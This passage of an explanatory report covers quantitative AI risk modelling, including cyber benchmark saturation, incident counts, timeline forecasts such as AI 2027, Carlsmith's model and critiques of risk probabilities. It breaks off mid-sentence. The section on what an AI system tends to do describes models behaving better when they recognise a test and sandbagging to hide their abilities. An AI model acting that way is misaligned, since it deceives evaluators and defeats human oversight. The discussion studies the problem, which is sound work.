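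The tasks were hard to rank by difficulty. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took over each task, but a task can be slow because it is tedious rather than difficult. *BountyBench* (2025) lists rewards from $10 to $30,485 for its vulnerabilities, but the SaferAI team found that such measures did not always track difficulty. So the team had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings by giving each task points for its position in each, and asked a specialist to check a sample. Any single ranking is an approximation, because AI systems sometimes solve a hard task and fail an easier one.

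A high benchmark score does not show that a model could carry out a real attack. Someone solving a Cybench puzzle knows that it has a solution, faces no defenders, and loses nothing by failing. BountyBench is closer to real work because it uses real software. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that the experts' estimates rose more steeply with the difficulty of BountyBench tasks than with that of Cybench tasks. The experts may have found BountyBench more relevant, or its tasks may simply have covered a wider range of difficulty. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses a more realistic test, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, but warns that even this test does not directly estimate how often real criminals would succeed.

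A low score can also mislead, because an AI system will look weaker than it is if testers give it poor tools or too little time. Murray and colleagues note that such an error would lower every input that depends on the test, in every scenario at once, and could matter more than any other uncertainty in the model.

### When AI outgrows the test

Cybench soon stopped meeting the condition that AI should be far from completing the test. GPT-4o scored 12.5% in May 2024, the best systems of early 2025 scored about 20%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which represented the state of the art in SaferAI's models, scored 55%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April, reports 100%. According to the website AI World, Anthropic had already declared the test no longer useful when it released the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Four months after SaferAI published its models, a real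 system had therefore matched, on Cybench, the hypothetical system that represented the higher level of ability in them.

Cybench scores also depend on the rules of the test. *CT0* (2026), a paper on AI models for cybersecurity, includes earlier runs in which each system had three tries at 33 of the tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 27 and a specialised system solved 28. The researchers then used a version with 171 guided subtasks, a single try and a small budget, on which the strongest system scored only 56%. This version makes the test informative again, but its 56% is not comparable with the 55% in SaferAI's models. Anyone who looked up the new score in those models would wrongly conclude that AI had hardly improved since 2025.

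Results for BountyBench are scarce. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page covers ten AI agents but has results for only 28% of the possible pairings of agent and task. AI companies have moved on to other tests. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic highlights four others, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Modellers who wanted to update the 12.5% figure that SaferAI used for late 2025 would probably have to run BountyBench themselves.

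Once an AI system can do every task in a benchmark, a table that converts scores into damage has no higher row for stronger systems. It gives the same damage for Mythos Preview as for anything stronger, so the result is only a minimum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the factors linked to Cybench double the damage at a full score, and that the factors linked to BountyBench multiply it by 1.2 at the 2025 score and by 2 at a full score. If a system has a full Cybench score but no new BountyBench score, the model gives damage between 2.4 and 4 times the baseline, and the true figure could be higher.

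Tests also hide differences between AI systems when the systems score close to the maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, which turn a weakness in software into a way to attack it. Many people missed this, partly because they first compared the two systems on tests where both scored close to the maximum.

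Several harder tests are available, but they may also saturate quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Two tests that SaferAI considered but did not choose have held up little better than Cybench. By August 2026, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the best scores were 93 on CVE-Bench and 83.6 on CyberGym. ExploitGym left more room for improvement, with a best score of 35 on its longer setting. Changing tests also requires asking the experts again, because their answers were about particular tasks.

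Murray and colleagues suggest a more lasting solution: combining many tests into one underlying measure of ability and linking the risk model to that. When one test becomes too easy, a harder one can extend the scale, provided that some AI systems have taken both. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives ability scores of this kind for science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The margin of error is still much wider for cybersecurity. For one 2026 model, it was 0.40, compared with 0.15 for science. Experts would also find it harder to imagine what criminals could do with an AI system of "ability 1.2" than with one that can find a particular flaw.

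### Incidents and the news

Incident reports show what has happened outside the laboratory. The AI Incident Database collects cases largely from the news, and the OECD runs a monitor that searches news articles automatically. Modellers can use these collections to see which harms occur, how the events unfold and how much damage they do. Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Rodriguez and colleagues used more than 12,000 real cases of attempted AI use in cyberattacks to choose representative attacks. Rodriguez's team asked experts which steps took at least a tenth of an attacker's resources, and estimated how much AI reduced the resources those steps required.

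Using incident counts to estimate a yearly rate is riskier, because more reporting looks the same as more harm. The $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI is about 3% of the estimated $500 billion lost worldwide. If better reporting raised that share to 5%, reported losses would rise to $25 billion even if crime stayed the same. News coverage has the same weakness, since editors run more stories about AI when readers are interested in it. It is also often unclear from the articles whether AI made any difference.

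Comparing two databases can help show whether a rise in recorded incidents comes from more incidents or better coverage. Suppose one database lists 60 incidents for a year and another lists 40, with 12 in both. The first contains 12 of the second's 40, or 30%. If the two collect cases independently, the first should also contain about 30% of all incidents, so the true total is about 60 ÷ 0.3, or 200. The next year they list 90 and 60, with 27 in both. The first now contains 45% of the second's cases, so the estimated total is 90 ÷ 0.45, again 200. Both lists grew by half because coverage improved. Ecologists use this method to count animals. It works less well for incidents collected from news, because databases that draw on the same newspapers will overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total too low.

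Even a reliable count would not show what caused a change. Murray and colleagues point out that AI's abilities and the pattern of attacks are both changing quickly, which makes it hard to attribute a rise in attacks to any particular level of ability. They also consider today's AI incident reports too scarce to support detailed models, and the reports may be of little use for predicting how the next system will behave.

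### What an AI system tends to do

Nearly all of this evidence is hardest to apply to loss of control. In AI-assisted crime, the intent comes from the criminal, so a model mainly needs estimates of what the AI system can do. A model of loss of control also needs an estimate of how often the system would use its abilities against people's wishes. There is no baseline for this risk, and trials that compare people with and without AI don't help, so the modeller has only tests of behaviour and a few incidents to work from.

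Tests of behaviour have to detect rare events. If an AI system behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, its rate of misbehaviour could still be about 0.03%, by the rule of thumb used for the weapons plots. For a system that handles 100 million tasks a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. Most might be trivial, but the test results wouldn't show how many were serious.

This calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A system that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly so that people underestimate its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Jackson and colleagues note that AI systems can fail in ways that hide the error, whereas in nuclear and aerospace engineering people can largely specify in advance how a machine might fail.

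A modeller can at least include this doubt as an input. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the system behaves well only in tests, in which case it misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, and that otherwise it misbehaves in 0.01%. The expected rate of misbehaviour is then about 0.21%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the tests are misleading. More tests of the same kind would barely change the estimate, since the system would pass them either way. Finding out whether the system can tell a test from real use would be more useful.

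### When advanced AI will arrive

A risk model for a future year needs an estimate of how capable AI will be by then. The usual method is to measure the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person, and extend the trend. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months in cybersecurity. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the institute later shortened the figure to 4.7 months, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Over two years, task length would grow eightfold if it doubled every eight months, and about 34-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months.

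The best-known model of this kind accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In the scenario, a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. This is an AI system that does the work of the best programmers at an AI company, only faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. One of the model's two methods started from the length of task that AI could already do and estimated how many doublings remained. The authors gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. They also assumed that AI would speed up AI research along the way. Leaving that last effect aside, the main equation is

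months needed = *T* × (1 − (1 − *A*)ⁿ) ÷ *A*

where *T* is the length of the first doubling in months, *A* is the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last, and *n* is the number of doublings. Suppose AI can do 15-minute tasks, a superhuman coder has to do tasks that take a person a working year, and the first doubling takes five months. That requires 13 doublings. At a constant pace they would take 65 months, but if each is 10% shorter than the last they take only 37.

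In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model. He objected mainly to the accelerating curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. In the example, even an unlimited number of doublings would take only 50 months, so the starting point hardly matters. If AI could only do tasks of about one second instead of 15 minutes, it would need ten more doublings. These would add 50 months at a constant pace, but only about eight on the accelerating curve. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed acceleration. Titotal also argued that the curve fitted past measurements poorly, and that many other curves would fit them at least as well and give very different dates.

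Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, agreed with some of the criticisms, and the team made corrections, but he defended the idea of acceleration. He argued that if AI eventually matches people on tasks of any length, the length it can handle has to become unlimited at some point, which a constant doubling time would never allow. Going from one-year to two-year tasks may also require fewer new skills than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks. These are good reasons to expect the curve to steepen eventually, but they don't show that it had already begun to steepen or that 10% was the right figure.

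In December 2025 the group released a new model. It calculates how computing power and the work of human and AI researchers produce progress, and how that progress lengthens the tasks AI can do, rather than extending a single trend over time. It put the full automation of coding several years later than the old model had, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In November 2026 the group brought its forecasts sharply forward again. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the forecasters wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development greatly. Before that, even the forecaster with the earliest date had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, the same effect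 that the group had revised down in 2025.

Publishing the model and its code made much of this visible. Titotal could change the starting point, run the model again and show that the result depended mostly on one assumption, which nobody could have found out from the forecast date alone. The measurements available in 2025 couldn't settle whether that assumption was true, because they were compatible with both kinds of curve. The later change of forecast doesn't settle it either, since AI can speed up research without each doubling being 10% shorter than the last.

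The date can matter more when a risk model covers a shorter period. Carlsmith's model runs to 2070, and raising the probability of its first premise from 65% to 100% increases his total only from 5% to 8% if his other numbers stay the same. In a model of the next five years, one forecaster might put the same input at 10% and another at 90%, which would change the total by a factor of nine. An earlier date would probably also raise the later probabilities, since people would have less time to learn how to control such systems.

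## Uncertainty about the probabilities and about the model

A forecaster who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% may be confident in that figure, or may think 2% or 30% nearly as reasonable. Uncertainty about which probability to assign is called second-order uncertainty, and modellers express it as a distribution over probabilities. This uncertainty is unusually large for AI. Martin, Chrisman and Englander, who built the interactive version of Carlsmith's model, remark that one AI expert may give 15% and another 80% for the same event, a gap that would be rare between two meteorologists forecasting rain.

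### What a spread of probabilities can mean

Disagreement among experts is the easiest kind of spread to measure. If half a panel answers 1% and the other half 19%, a distribution with two peaks describes the panel's answers, even if every member is certain of their own. A distribution can also describe one person's uncertainty, as when a forecaster wavers between 5% and 15%.

Modellers also use distributions to show how far new evidence would move an estimate. Suppose two people both put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%. One expects next year's experiments to change that to either 1% or 19%, while the other can't think of any experiment that would change it by more than 0.1 percentage points. If they had to decide today how much to spend on prevention, they should choose the same amount. But only the first has a good reason to wait for the experiments or to pay for them.

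Estimates can agree closely even when each has a wide uncertainty range. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that estimates from 241 AI models averaged 10.2%. The middle 90% of these estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than human experts give. Language models are trained on much the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that the right answer is near 10%. Newer models gave about the same estimates as older ones but higher upper bounds, indicating greater uncertainty.

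Disagreement also doesn't show how much there is to learn. Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could in principle settle their panel's disagreements about who is exposed to which risks. The disagreements about who should be responsible for a risk were mostly about values, so more data would not resolve them.

### Fitting a curve to the reviewers' answers

The interactive model measures disagreement among the people who reviewed Carlsmith's report. For each of his six premises, it converts their probabilities into log-odds and fits a normal distribution, centred on the reviewers' median and with the same variance as their answers. It then converts this distribution back into probabilities, which gives a logit-normal distribution.

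Suppose three reviewers give a premise probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. Their log-odds are −2.2, 0 and 2.2, with a standard deviation of 2.2. A bell curve fitted to these log-odds has 90% of its area between −3.6 and 3.6, which corresponds to probabilities from 2.6% to 97.4%. A bell curve fitted directly to the three probabilities would have a 90% range from −16% to 116%, which includes impossible values.

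A Monte Carlo simulation then multiplies values drawn from the six curves. When the curves are centred on the median across all reviewers, about 10% of the results are above 17% and about 5% are above 27%. Martin, Chrisman and Englander take this to mean that about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%.

These experts are imaginary, however, because the computer assembles each one from six separate draws, one for each premise. Among Carlsmith's twelve real reviewers, Kokotajlo gave a total of 65% and Soares 77%, so a sixth of the reviewers were far above a level that only a twentieth of the imaginary experts exceed. Twelve people are a small sample, but the gap probably arises because separate draws rarely produce anyone as consistently pessimistic as Soares. His off-the-cuff answers to the six premises multiplied to 69%, so each was at least 69%.

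### "Dissolving AI Risk"

In "'Dissolving' AI Risk" (2022), Alex Bates, an economist who writes online as Froolow, used probability distributions to argue that the typical estimate of AI risk is much too high. The essay later won a $25,000 third prize from Open Philanthropy, though the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

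Bates asked 42 people from online forums about AI risk and related subjects to estimate the steps of a model adapted from Carlsmith's, leaving out the question of whether advanced AI would arrive. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and about 5% of them were above 50%. Bates summarised the results with the geometric mean of the odds, which gave 1.6%.

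The results are lopsided because one low answer makes the whole product small, and even an answer of 100% can't raise it again. Suppose a model has two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. Multiplying the two averages gives 50% × 50%, or 25%. But the four equally likely combinations give 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, so the result is below 25% three times out of four, and the median is 9%. With six such steps, multiplying the averages gives 1.6%, while the median is 0.07%.

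Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, but that there is a small chance we live in one where it is extremely high. On this view, funders should spend more on finding out which of these worlds we live in and less on debating the average risk.

### Mean or median

The four results in the two-step example have a mean of 25%, exactly the figure that came from multiplying the averages. Replacing single numbers with distributions lowered the median and left the mean alone. The same thing happened in Bates's survey. The mean of the 5,000 results was 9.65%, and when a reader asked Bates to multiply the ordinary averages of the answers to each step, the product was 9.74%. The small difference probably comes from questions that some people skipped. So the simulation had almost no effect on the mean, and the drop from nearly 10% to 1.6% came from summarising the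 results with a different kind of average. (The original 18.7% was higher because Bates had averaged the answers to each step by the geometric mean of the odds.)

The gap between mean and median can be large in ordinary surveys too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median estimate was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

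Several readers objected that anyone who has to make a single decision should use the mean. Bates had compared the problem to buying a house that might have faulty wiring. Suppose a careless electrician wired one in five houses in a neighbourhood, and those houses have a 50% chance of catching fire within a year, while the others have a 1% chance. For a buyer who can't tell them apart, the chance of a fire is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1%, or 10.8%. The median is 1%, but an insurer who used it to price cover for a $300,000 house would charge $3,000 instead of the fair price of $32,400, and would soon be bankrupt.

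This objection seems right, for the same reason that someone unsure which of two experts' theories is true should average the experts' probabilities. Bates replied that either kind of average could be defended, and that the distribution mattered more than any summary of it, because dangerous and safe worlds need different policies.

That reply has some force when people can find out which risk they face. Suppose rewiring a house costs $20,000 and lowers a 50% risk to 1%. Counting only the first year, an owner who rewires without checking gains $9,400 on average, while one who first finds out who did the wiring, and rewires only if necessary, gains $25,400. The information is therefore worth up to $16,000, and nobody could calculate that from the 10.8% alone.

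But Bates's survey measured disagreement between people, which is different from uncertainty about which possible world we live in. Someone who is sure that a step has a 50% chance gives the same answer as someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, depending on how hard the technical problem is. Only the second person thinks that learning more could change the estimate that much. The survey can't distinguish these two people, so it doesn't show that there is a 50% chance that we live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

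The direction of the effect also depends on how the modeller arranges the steps. Suppose instead that humanity survives only if two things go right, and that each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance. The median chance of survival is 9%, so the median risk is 91%, while the mean risk is 75%. In this case, uncertainty makes the risk look higher. Martin, Chrisman and Englander found that adding uncertainty to Carlsmith's numbers lowered the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% but barely changed the mean, and they concluded that the drop in risk was an illusion.

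Bates had borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no signs of alien civilisations. The effect is real in their case because they wanted the probability that the number of other civilisations is zero, which depends on the low end of the distribution. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy had a thousand other civilisations or none, the average would be 500, but there would be a 50% chance that it had none. The probability of a catastrophe, by contrast, is itself an average over the possibilities.

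### Doubts that move together

The mean is unaffected by uncertainty only if the uncertainties about different steps are independent. In general,

mean of the product = product of the means + covariance

where the covariance is positive if the two probabilities tend to be high together. Suppose the two steps in the example are either both 10% or both 90%. The product is then equally likely to be 1% or 81%, and its mean is 41% instead of 25%. The covariance is the other 16 percentage points. With six such steps, the mean is 27% if they all move together and 1.6% if they are independent.

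Bates's respondents gave correlated answers. When Bates kept each person's answers together instead of mixing them with other people's, the mean rose from 9.65% to about 17%. Bates accepted that mixing might have roughly halved the result, but thought this mattered little when the estimates differed by factors of ten or more. The difference matters more to someone who wants the mean, because the correlation changed the mean more than anything else in the simulation did.

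Whether to keep each person's answers together depends on why the answers are correlated. If pessimists share a theory of how AI will behave, and that theory is either right or wrong, each person's answers should stay together, as they do in SaferAI's simulation. If some people are gloomy by temperament, mixing answers from different people may remove a bias. The survey answers don't show which explanation is correct, so a modeller should calculate the result both ways.

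Forecasters can also allow for the correlation by raising the later probabilities, as Soares wanted. In the example where the steps move together, if the first step happens, there is a 90% chance that both probabilities are 90%, so the chance of the second step rises from 50% to 82%. Forecasters can then multiply 50% by 82% to get 41%, without using distributions.

### Extreme losses

Distributions can be too narrow even when the model has the right steps. SaferAI's experts give three-point estimates, which consist of a best guess, a lowest value and a highest value. Murray and colleagues explain that such estimates describe uncertainty about an average, not how much individual cases vary. The estimates will therefore probably understate the total risk when a few extreme cases cause most of the harm.

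Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 successful attacks cost $100,000 and one costs $1 billion. The average is about $1.1 million. An expert who has studied a hundred attacks has probably never seen a billion-dollar one, and might give a best guess of $100,000 and a range from $50,000 to $500,000. From these estimates, SaferAI's formula for the average gives $158,000, about a seventh of the true average. The fitted curve also has a maximum, so simulations from it can never produce a billion-dollar attack.

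Even a simulation that used the true average damage per attack would miss how much the total varies from year to year. Suppose there are 100 successful attacks a year, and they cause $10 million of damage in about nine years out of ten and more than $1 billion in the tenth. A simulation that multiplies 100 attacks by an average of $1.1 million gives $110 million every time, which is not the damage in any actual year. An insurer or a government preparing for a bad year would want to know that the damage could exceed $1 billion.

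One solution is to run two simulations, one inside the other. The outer one draws values for what the experts don't know, such as the share of attacks that are extremely expensive. For each of those values, the inner one simulates many years of individual attacks. Murray and colleagues left this out to keep the model simple, but list it as a possible extension. They also recommend modelling extreme losses separately. Both approaches require an estimate of how rare the expensive attacks are, which is hard to make from a short record.

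### If the model itself is wrong

All these methods change the numbers in a model and leave its steps alone. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider the possibility that the whole argument is mistaken. Their test case was the claim that a new particle collider might destroy the Earth, which physicists had calculated to be extremely unlikely. Such a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

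P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X means that the catastrophe happens, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X | A) is the probability of X given A.

Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a million, but you think there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and that the risk would be 1% if it were. The case where the model is right adds just under one in a million to the total risk, and the case where it is wrong adds 1% × 1%, or 100 in a million. The total is about a hundred times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong.

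Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail. The background theory may be wrong, the model may apply it badly, or the calculation may contain a mistake. In Carlsmith's argument, the theory is that AI systems with the wrong goals would have reason to seek power, the model is the chain of six premises, and the calculation is the multiplication. If you give the theory an 80% chance of being adequate, the model a 70% chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the calculation a 99% chance of being correct, the whole argument has about a 55% chance of being sound.

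The calculation itself may also contain errors. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use, and a study that found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The correction makes a dramatic difference only to very low estimates. If there is a 1% chance that Carlsmith's model is wrong, and the risk is 1% in that case, his 5% becomes 4.96%. Thorstad, the most optimistic of Carlsmith's reviewers, estimated the total risk at one in five million. If there is a 1% chance that his reasoning is wrong, and the risk is 5% in that case, the total becomes 0.05%, about 2,500 times his figure. The correction lowers very high estimates. If there is a 30% chance that Soares's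 argument is wrong, and the risk is 5% in that case, his 77% becomes 55%.

No model supplies the chance that it is wrong or the risk if it is. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody is likely to have accurate values for either, but argue that rough ones are enough to show that a tiny estimate can't be taken at face value. Their argument is convincing as a warning, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. In the one-in-a-million example, using 0.1% for both numbers gives a total of two in a million, while using 10% for both gives one in a hundred. The answer depends almost entirely on the two guesses. Using a second model to estimate them wouldn't solve the problem, because that model could be wrong too.

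A second argument about the catastrophe itself can help if it is independent of the first. If two arguments both give a risk of one in a million, and each separately has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. If the risk is 1% when all the available arguments are flawed, adding the second argument lowers the total risk from about 100 in a million to two in a million.

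Independent arguments about AI are hard to find. The interactive model and Bates's survey both use versions of Carlsmith's steps, so a serious flaw in the steps would affect all three. Jackson and colleagues treat the use of several models as an open problem. They note that people who study catastrophic AI risks disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers, and usually convey this disagreement by describing several scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

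### Weighing inside and outside views

One way to estimate AI risk if a model is wrong is to ask what you would believe without the model. Carlsmith's model takes the inside view, which estimates risk from the causes in the case itself. The outside view estimates it from how similar cases turned out. The interactive model lets users combine the two views by choosing the ratio of their weights.

For example, suppose the inside view gives a risk of 5% and the outside view gives 1%. If the inside view has three times the weight of the outside view, the weighted average is 4%. If the weights are equal, it is 3%. The research fellows at Martin's workshop recommended equal weights, which gave the outside view more influence than the model's default setting did.

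The choice of similar cases can matter more than the weights. Advanced AI can be compared to the arrival of a more intelligent species, as when humans displaced many other animals. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can also be compared to earlier predictions of catastrophe, which have often been wrong, or to forecasts about new technologies, which have often exaggerated their effects. If the first comparison raises someone's outside view from 1% to 20%, the equally weighted average of their inside and outside views rises from 3% to 12.5%.

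Many of the failed predictions were warnings about what would happen if nobody acted, and then people acted. That is a good reason to expect some response to the danger from AI, but not to dismiss the warnings that prompt it. The failure of every prediction of human extinction so far is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

General doubt about long arguments may help explain why forecasters and specialists disagree. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters agreed with AI specialists on many questions about AI progress but remained much less worried about extinction. Someone who doubts long arguments may already have given each premise a lower probability for that reason. Averaging the model's result with a low outside view would then count the same doubt twice.

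The weights themselves are guesses. To base them on evidence, a modeller would need a track record of many detailed models of unprecedented disasters, showing how often they were more accurate than simple comparisons with the past. No such record exists for catastrophes like the one Carlsmith describes. A threefold weight on the inside view is therefore a judgement about how far to trust the model, and users who disagree with it should change it like any other input.

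## Whether such a model can be tested

If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. Nobody can check a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this way, because the catastrophe can happen only once and might leave no survivors. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) concludes that governments should not base policy on such estimates.

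The two computer scientists argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to similar past events, by applying a reliable theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI. A state owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and in their view it can't base one on estimates of this risk. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities for one-off events, or to companies using them.

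### No past cases and no theory

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The choice of which drivers count as similar might change the estimate by only about 20%. People have proposed comparing human extinction with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

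Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, offers the best-known defence of such comparisons. In 2015 no country had left the euro, but a forecaster could still compare a Greek exit with other failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such comparisons for political events, but think human extinction caused by AI is much less like anything that has happened before.

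Critics are right that extinction as a whole has no record to test a model against, but a model divides it into steps, and some steps do have a record. Researchers have measured AI progress for years, and those measurements bear on Carlsmith's first premise. They have no such record for his fifth, that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power. The critics' objection is therefore most useful when a reader applies it to one input at a time.

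A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. AI forecasters have nothing comparable. Some assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is much shakier and doesn't help predict whether people could control such an AI.

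One reader of the essay added that an estimate of AI risk, unlike one of asteroid risk, has to include what people do. Companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product, so there is no natural "no precautions" case to start from. A modeller can deal with this by making the human response a separate step, with a probability that readers can change.

Jackson and colleagues would set a lower standard than the asteroid calculation. In their view, a risk model exists to give decision makers enough information to decide reasonably under uncertainty, which doesn't require perfect prediction. By that standard, a model is good enough if officials would decide better with it than with whatever they would use instead.

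### Telling two forecasters apart

Without cases or a theory, a forecaster must rely on personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster gave chances of extinction that differed by a factor of at least 100. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the forecasters' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer. They also argue that no track record can show who is good at estimating very unlikely events, so a government could not decide whose estimates to trust by comparing forecasters' records on other questions.

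They support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G. Both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G reports 1% even for a one-in-a-million event. F is clearly the better forecaster, and they ask how many forecasts it would take to tell this from the scores.

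The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for someone who was certain and right, and falls further below zero the less likely the forecaster thought the outcome was. F and G differ on only 1% of events, and even there F's average lead is just 0.0025 points. Over all events, the lead is 0.000025 points per forecast. Luck moves a single score by about half a point, and reducing the effect of luck tenfold takes a hundred times as many forecasts. If *ε* is the lowest probability that G will report, the number of forecasts needed grows in proportion to

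1 ÷ *ε*⁴

which is 100 million when *ε* is 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance that F outscores G. (They leave out constant factors, which would raise the figure to about two billion.) With the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, they get about a trillion.

These numbers are so large mainly because F and G forecast different events, so most of the noise comes from one of them having easier or luckier questions. If both forecasted the same events, they would get identical scores on 99% of them, and that noise would cancel out. About 110,000 forecasts would then be enough, or about 1,100 if the organiser asked only about events with a true probability below 1%.

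An even simpler check is to count how many of the events G considers unlikely actually happen. If G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, either G is overestimating or something with a 5% chance has occurred. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the overestimation of rare events undetectable. But the 300 events would have to be things like plane crashes and coups, and skill at predicting them might not carry over to AI. This is the problem of past cases again, and it is a much stronger objection than the one about the hundred million forecasts.

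### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most published estimates of AI risk are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about AI are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring may also raise the estimates. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, so anyone who is unsure has a reason to estimate high.

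The selection of forecasters is a real concern, as it was for the expert surveys, but the argument about scoring is weaker. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 3%. The answer with the best expected score is the mean, about 1%, even though the middle value is 0.1%. In this case the scoring rule rewards the right answer, because a decision maker also needs the mean for a single decision, as the buyer of the house with doubtful wiring did.

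Long-range forecasts also take decades to score. Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by rewarding people for predicting each other's answers, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it worked for forecasts about Covid policies. But the method assumes that extra effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and they doubt that it does when there is so little evidence to study. Now that the tournament's medians are public, future participants could also score well by copying them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* defends the method by arguing that even modest gains in knowledge, limited to the next one to five years, would save an enormous number of lives on average. This argument holds only if the gains are real, which reciprocal scoring alone can't establish.

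### What a government owes

The last part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say a government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly has to explain the sacrifice to those who would have benefited, and that a forecaster's estimate of a 10% risk is not an adequate explanation. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk.

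A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also argued that policies that do well when the risk is negligible should be required to do well when it is high.

Declining to estimate the risk doesn't avoid the problem either, because the government still has to decide whether to act. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The rule pays for itself if the chance of disaster without it is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if nobody has estimated it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state needs a justification for restricting people but not for leaving them alone. That is a respectable principle, but people exposed to the danger can also ask the government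 to justify not acting.

Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for reasons is a good argument against using a bare number or a survey average, both of which they think policymakers should ignore. It is a much weaker argument against an explainable model, since they ask forecasters to publish their methods and evidence. They also support forecasting nearer events, such as test scores and economic effects, if the question measures something important. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance in university exams.

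### How AI forecasts have fared

The 2022 tournament included many short-term questions, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress and overestimated progress in climate technology. These are the chances they gave to the AI results that actually occurred:

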